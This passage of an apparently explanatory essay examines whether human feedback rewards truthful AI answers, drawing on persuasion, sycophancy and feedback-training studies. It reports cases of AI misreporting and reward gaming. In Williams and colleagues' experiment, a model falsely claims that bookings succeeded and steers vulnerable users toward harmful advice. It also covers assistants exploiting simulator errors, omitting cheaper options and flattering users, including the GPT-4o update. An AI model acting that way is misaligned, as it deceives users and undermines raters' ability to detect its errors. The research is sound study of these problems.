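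Costello and colleagues also measured something close to approval, with mixed results. In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and thought its arguments were stronger. These people had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so the promoting AI was also agreeing with them. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking AI got higher ratings, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

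The effect of promotion was easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell 19 points, to below its starting level. A debate opponent would supply a similar rebuttal, but without the announcement that the other side had lied.

### Questions with a right answer

Quiz questions are closer to what raters judge. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer questions correctly while a partner tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer. The questions included trivia, illusions and forecasts. When the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, people chose its answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for a wrong one.

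That looks like a large advantage for truth, but people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% of the answers right. With Claude arguing for the right answer they got 82.4%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one they got 55.1%. False advice therefore moved people by 15.1 points and true advice by only 12.2. (The published figures don't quite fit together, since anyone who followed true advice should have been right. If the correct figure is 88.6%, true advice moved people by about 18 points.)

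True advice could correct fewer people, because only about 30% would have been wrong without it. Its gain of 12.2 points means that it persuaded, on balance, 41% of them, while false advice persuaded 22% of those who would have been right. True advice was thus about twice as persuasive among the people whose answers it could change, much as in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues. The quiz takers also seemed to learn, following Claude's false advice less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question, with no clear decline for its true advice.

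This resistance depends on knowing something about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about physics, logic and probability that students got right only about half the time. Each student first answered 30 questions and said how confident they were. GPT-4.5 then discussed five of the questions with the student, arguing for an assigned answer.

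GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer to the question they felt least sure about. In the first experiment, it succeeded 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The first conversation, before GPT-4.5 had any track record, was about a question the student felt very confident about. When GPT-4.5 disagreed in that conversation, it succeeded 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this second comparison, but it fits the quiz results. People who were confident and right presumably had reasons that a false argument had to overcome.

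The students' trust depended on whether they saw the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of them on the last question, compared with 95% for a model that had always been right. When they didn't, the figures were 89% and 90%.

A record of accurate advice can make people easier to mislead. In another experiment, the model gave each student four rounds of correct advice, confirmed each time. In the last conversation, it talked 67% of students out of the correct answer they were most confident of. An opportunistic model of the kind Cotra describes, truthful wherever people can check, would earn this sort of trust.

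### From changed minds to approved answers

A change in political opinion is a poor stand-in for approval of a factual answer. A listener can move ten points towards a policy without accepting anything false, whereas a rater has to decide whether the answer is right and may be able to look something up or run a test. In training, a rater's verdict is also usually recorded straight away, before any persuasive effect has had time to fade. Among people whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

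The studies of persuasion also measure how much people change their minds, whereas reward depends on what they believe afterwards. A true answer that the rater already believed changes nobody's mind but still earns approval. In the earlier formula, being right raises the chance that people accept an answer by $1 - M - F$, the share of right answers they accept minus the share of wrong answers they accept. The experiments with factual questions give rough values.

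| Questions | Accepted when the AI was right | Accepted when it was wrong | Value of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz that people get 70% right alone (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | 82–89% | 45–46% | 37 to 43 points |
| Science and logic, student confident (Jones and colleagues) | 84% | 57% | 27 points |
| Science and logic, student unsure (Jones and colleagues) | 76% | 82% | about zero |

The rows for students cover only cases where the AI contradicted them, so they leave out right answers that the student would have accepted at once. Even so, being right helps less when the judge knows less. On the quiz, truthful answers are clearly the easier way to win approval. When people are unsure, which is when they most need help, a correct answer wins no more approval than a wrong one.

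In all these experiments, the researchers also chose which side the AI would argue for, whereas a model in training chooses its own answer. If judges approve true and false answers equally often, the model's choice depends on the other senses of "cheapest". Those may favour accuracy when the model knows many relevant facts, as GPT-5.6 apparently did, but probably not on hard questions it hasn't solved.

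## Whether errors surface later and reach the people who train the model

A rater who approves a false answer today may find out next week that it was wrong. By then training against such answers, developers could discourage bluffing even when nobody could have caught it at the time. For this to work, the error must have a consequence that the user can see, and the user must trace it back to the answer. The user's complaint must then reach the training data before training has rewarded many similar answers.

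Suppose an assistant says it has booked a flight for next month, but the booking failed. No confirmation email arrives, so the traveller soon realises which answer was false and goes back to the chat to rate it thumbs-down. If the developer trains on a month's ratings at a time, this rating arrives early enough to count against false claims of success.

Suppose a chatbot gives someone a wrong explanation of why a medieval war broke out, and nothing goes wrong as a result. The person may repeat the explanation for years, and if a history book eventually contradicts it, they probably won't remember where they heard it. Any thumbs-up they gave the chatbot's answer stays in the data.

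Many answers fall in between. A patient who recovers slowly after following a chatbot's advice can see the outcome but can't tell whether the advice caused it. A bug in a program may be obvious and easy to trace once it appears, but not appear for a year.

Some errors drop out at each stage, and the fractions that remain multiply. Suppose 60% of false answers have a visible consequence, users trace half of those to the answer and report a fifth of the ones they trace, and half of the reports arrive in time. Developers then catch 3% of false answers. On the hard question used earlier, an honest attempt earned 0.38 and an undetected falsehood earned 0.7, so a caught falsehood would have to lose about 10 points for honest attempts to score higher on average.

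### How often users complain

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for complaints in 100,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. AI models labelled the conversations and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed. In one common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it.

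The 79% overstates how often users miss false answers. It includes answers that were accurate but missed the point of the question. In 63% of all the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so the conversation couldn't include a complaint about the answer. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. Some users may also have discovered the error later, but a developer relying on the conversations wouldn't know that.

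Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers, so these results provide little evidence about how people react to newer models.

### Training on immediate reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns when feedback comes too early for errors to surface. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the reactions of simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones.

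In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error message that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if there had been no error, or to talk the user out of booking. In one conversation, it told a couple planning their anniversary that it had reserved a table at a rooftop restaurant.

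The couple would have found out when they arrived, but training would already have rewarded the model by then. Across the settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A complaint that arrived several rounds later could still help developers repair the model, but it would be too late to prevent the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking. When one user wondered whether subtitles would make a film festival tiring, the model agreed that they could and suggested trying a shorter film first. A false claim of a successful booking would have come to light, but a user who takes this advice will probably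 never learn that the booking system was down.

The model also learned to treat users differently depending on how they were described. Williams and colleagues set up conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, and gave the model notes on each user's character. After training, the model gave a chef sensible advice when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his staff and family were to blame for his stress when they described him as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

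This targeting weakens the idea that users will report errors, because the people most likely to object are the ones who get good answers. But the experiment can't show how common the problem is, because AI models played the users and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The researchers also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate it, which makes annotators harder to target individually.

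### Rating answers in hindsight

Developers could instead wait for the consequences, or simulate them, before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight feedback, which is based on what the rater expects to happen, from hindsight feedback, which the rater gives after seeing what happened or a simulation of it.

Let $s$ be the facts that decide how a purchase turns out, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after talking to an assistant. The two kinds of feedback estimate

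$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

where $U$ is how well things are expected to go for the customer, $b$ is what the customer believes about the facts, and $P$ is what the simulator predicts. The assistant can change $b$ by what it says. It can't change $P$ if the simulator doesn't read the conversation.

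Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K, so one that has it is worth 1 and one that lacks it is worth −1. An assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K, and the customer buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true. The expected value of the purchase is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it falls to −1 when the customer learns the truth. The false claim therefore earns a high rating if the customer gives feedback at the time of purchase (foresight feedback) and a low one if the customer gives it after learning the truth (hindsight feedback).

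The simulation has to look far enough ahead. Suppose each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the value of a single step can vary by at most $R$. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two courses of action by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short simulation can therefore miss much of a harm that develops slowly.

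Liang and colleagues tested the method on restaurant recommendations, advice about courses and an online shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where only the assistant could see the products' features. A larger Llama model played the customers. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided what to buy and chose which shop had served it better. In the hindsight version, it was told whether the product it had bought met its requirement before it chose between the shops. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

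The researchers also scored how well customers actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when $1,438 would have been enough scored 0.77. After training on immediate feedback, one model earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the true score was 0.18.

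Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of the trained models. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and the study counted a return as regret.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating afterwards | True score | Regret rate |
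|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people liked the two assistants about equally, so truthfulness neither raised the better assistant's approval nor lowered it much. After they learned the outcome, they rated the better assistant about one point higher. The shopping was imaginary, though, and the experimenters told every buyer whether the product was suitable, which real customers have to find out for themselves.

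### What the simulator has to get right

Hindsight feedback still helped when the simulator was less accurate. For the model above, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own, much smaller model. Customers' true score fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but remained well above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator give the assistant no reason to deceive, because nothing it says can change them. But the assistant can still influence which product the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly assumes that every television from one brand has 8K, the assistant earns more reward by steering customers towards that brand. Training can then reward the assistant for exploiting the simulator's mistakes, just as it can reward exploiting a human rater's misconceptions.

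A shop is easy to simulate because a list of features is enough to determine whether a product is suitable. A model would have to predict the market to simulate the results of investment advice. The explanation of the medieval war may have no consequences to simulate.

Hindsight feedback can also miss a better option that the user never hears about. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met the requirement. The simulation gave no information about products the customer hadn't bought, so the assistant lost no reward for leaving out the cheaper one.

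If a model learns honesty on tasks where people discover its errors, that honesty may carry over to questions where they don't. Liang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model only on shopping conversations and tested it on unrelated questions. Its average score for avoiding making things up rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43. This is a modest gain in a small model, and it can't show what a more capable model would do if it could tell which of its errors people would discover.

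An AI model provided the feedback during training, and this feedback is only useful if it resembles human feedback. In a separate test, the model chose the same shop as most people in all 10 scenarios. That is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all 10.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A problem did surface after OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The model had become too flattering, and the company withdrew the update. Before the release, automated tests looked good, but some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could hold up a release, and it went ahead because users in the small trials had reacted well.

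According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. Management still approved the version, which had done best in trials because users came back more often.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day, so the error was corrected faster than most product errors are.

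But this error was unusually easy to see. Anyone could recognise the flattery by reading an answer, without waiting for bad advice to fail. The change also affected a product with 500 million weekly users, so many people saw it at once. A plausible false statement about a rare disease would be harder to catch, because few people would ask about the disease and most of them couldn't tell that the answer was wrong.

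Less obvious flattery lasted longer. The Decoder reports that the restored version had problems with sycophancy too, and experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem was industry-wide and had no easy fix. By October, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had brought back a warmer tone in a later model because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people eventually became dissatisfied with flattering advice, but they may not if they never find out that the advice was bad.

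### Whether people go back to flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, the version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, so it was flattering people months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

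Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who used the flattering version felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who used the critical one. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

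These differences may overstate the appeal of flattery, because there was no neutral model for comparison. The critical model was told to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and some participants may have rated it lower because it was harsh. The live conversations also lacked an independent verdict on who had been in the wrong.

People also gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, before the advice could have affected the quarrel, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used the chatbot again after losing a friend. They might well not blame the chatbot, because someone who considers the advice impartial is more likely to blame the friend. Participants often described the flattering model as objective, fair or honest, and in the preprint they did so about as often as people who had talked to the critical one.

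Ratings from real use offer some evidence of what happens after people act on advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

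Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell below the usual level when people had handed over a moral judgement or acted against their values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". When people had instead adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above the usual level. This may be because people can see that a message has upset their partner, but a false belief can feel the same to them as a true one. The comparison covers only people who left a rating and doesn't establish why their ratings differed, but it fits the idea that feedback corrects the errors that users can notice.

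### What people do after finding an error

People become more careful when they learn that a chatbot was wrong. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students became more careful only if they saw the correct answers, and even then many followed a model that had repeatedly misled them.

Outside the laboratory, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that people became more cautious after meeting deceptive information from a model, but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it. Freel et al. (2025) describe some earlier studies of automated systems in which any noticeable error reduced trust by about the same amount, and others in which the effect depended on how easily people could detect the error and how they interpreted it.

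Many people keep using chatbots but change what they use them for. Columbia Journalism Review describes research in which people used chatbots for a quick overview of a news topic but relied on established outlets for deeper research and important stories. This protects them where mistakes matter most. But they may then be asking chatbots the questions whose answers they are least likely to check, which would leave more errors undiscovered.

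None of these studies measured how many people stop using a chatbot after finding an error. If many do, developers may learn less from their departures than from complaints. The most common pattern in Potts and Sudhof's failed conversations was the user abruptly leaving, which doesn't show what was wrong with the answer.

A model's ratings can even improve when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 80 users rate a chatbot 4 out of 5, and 20 who have found serious errors rate it 2, for an average of 3.6. If those 20 leave, the average rises to 4, though the chatbot's answers are no more accurate.
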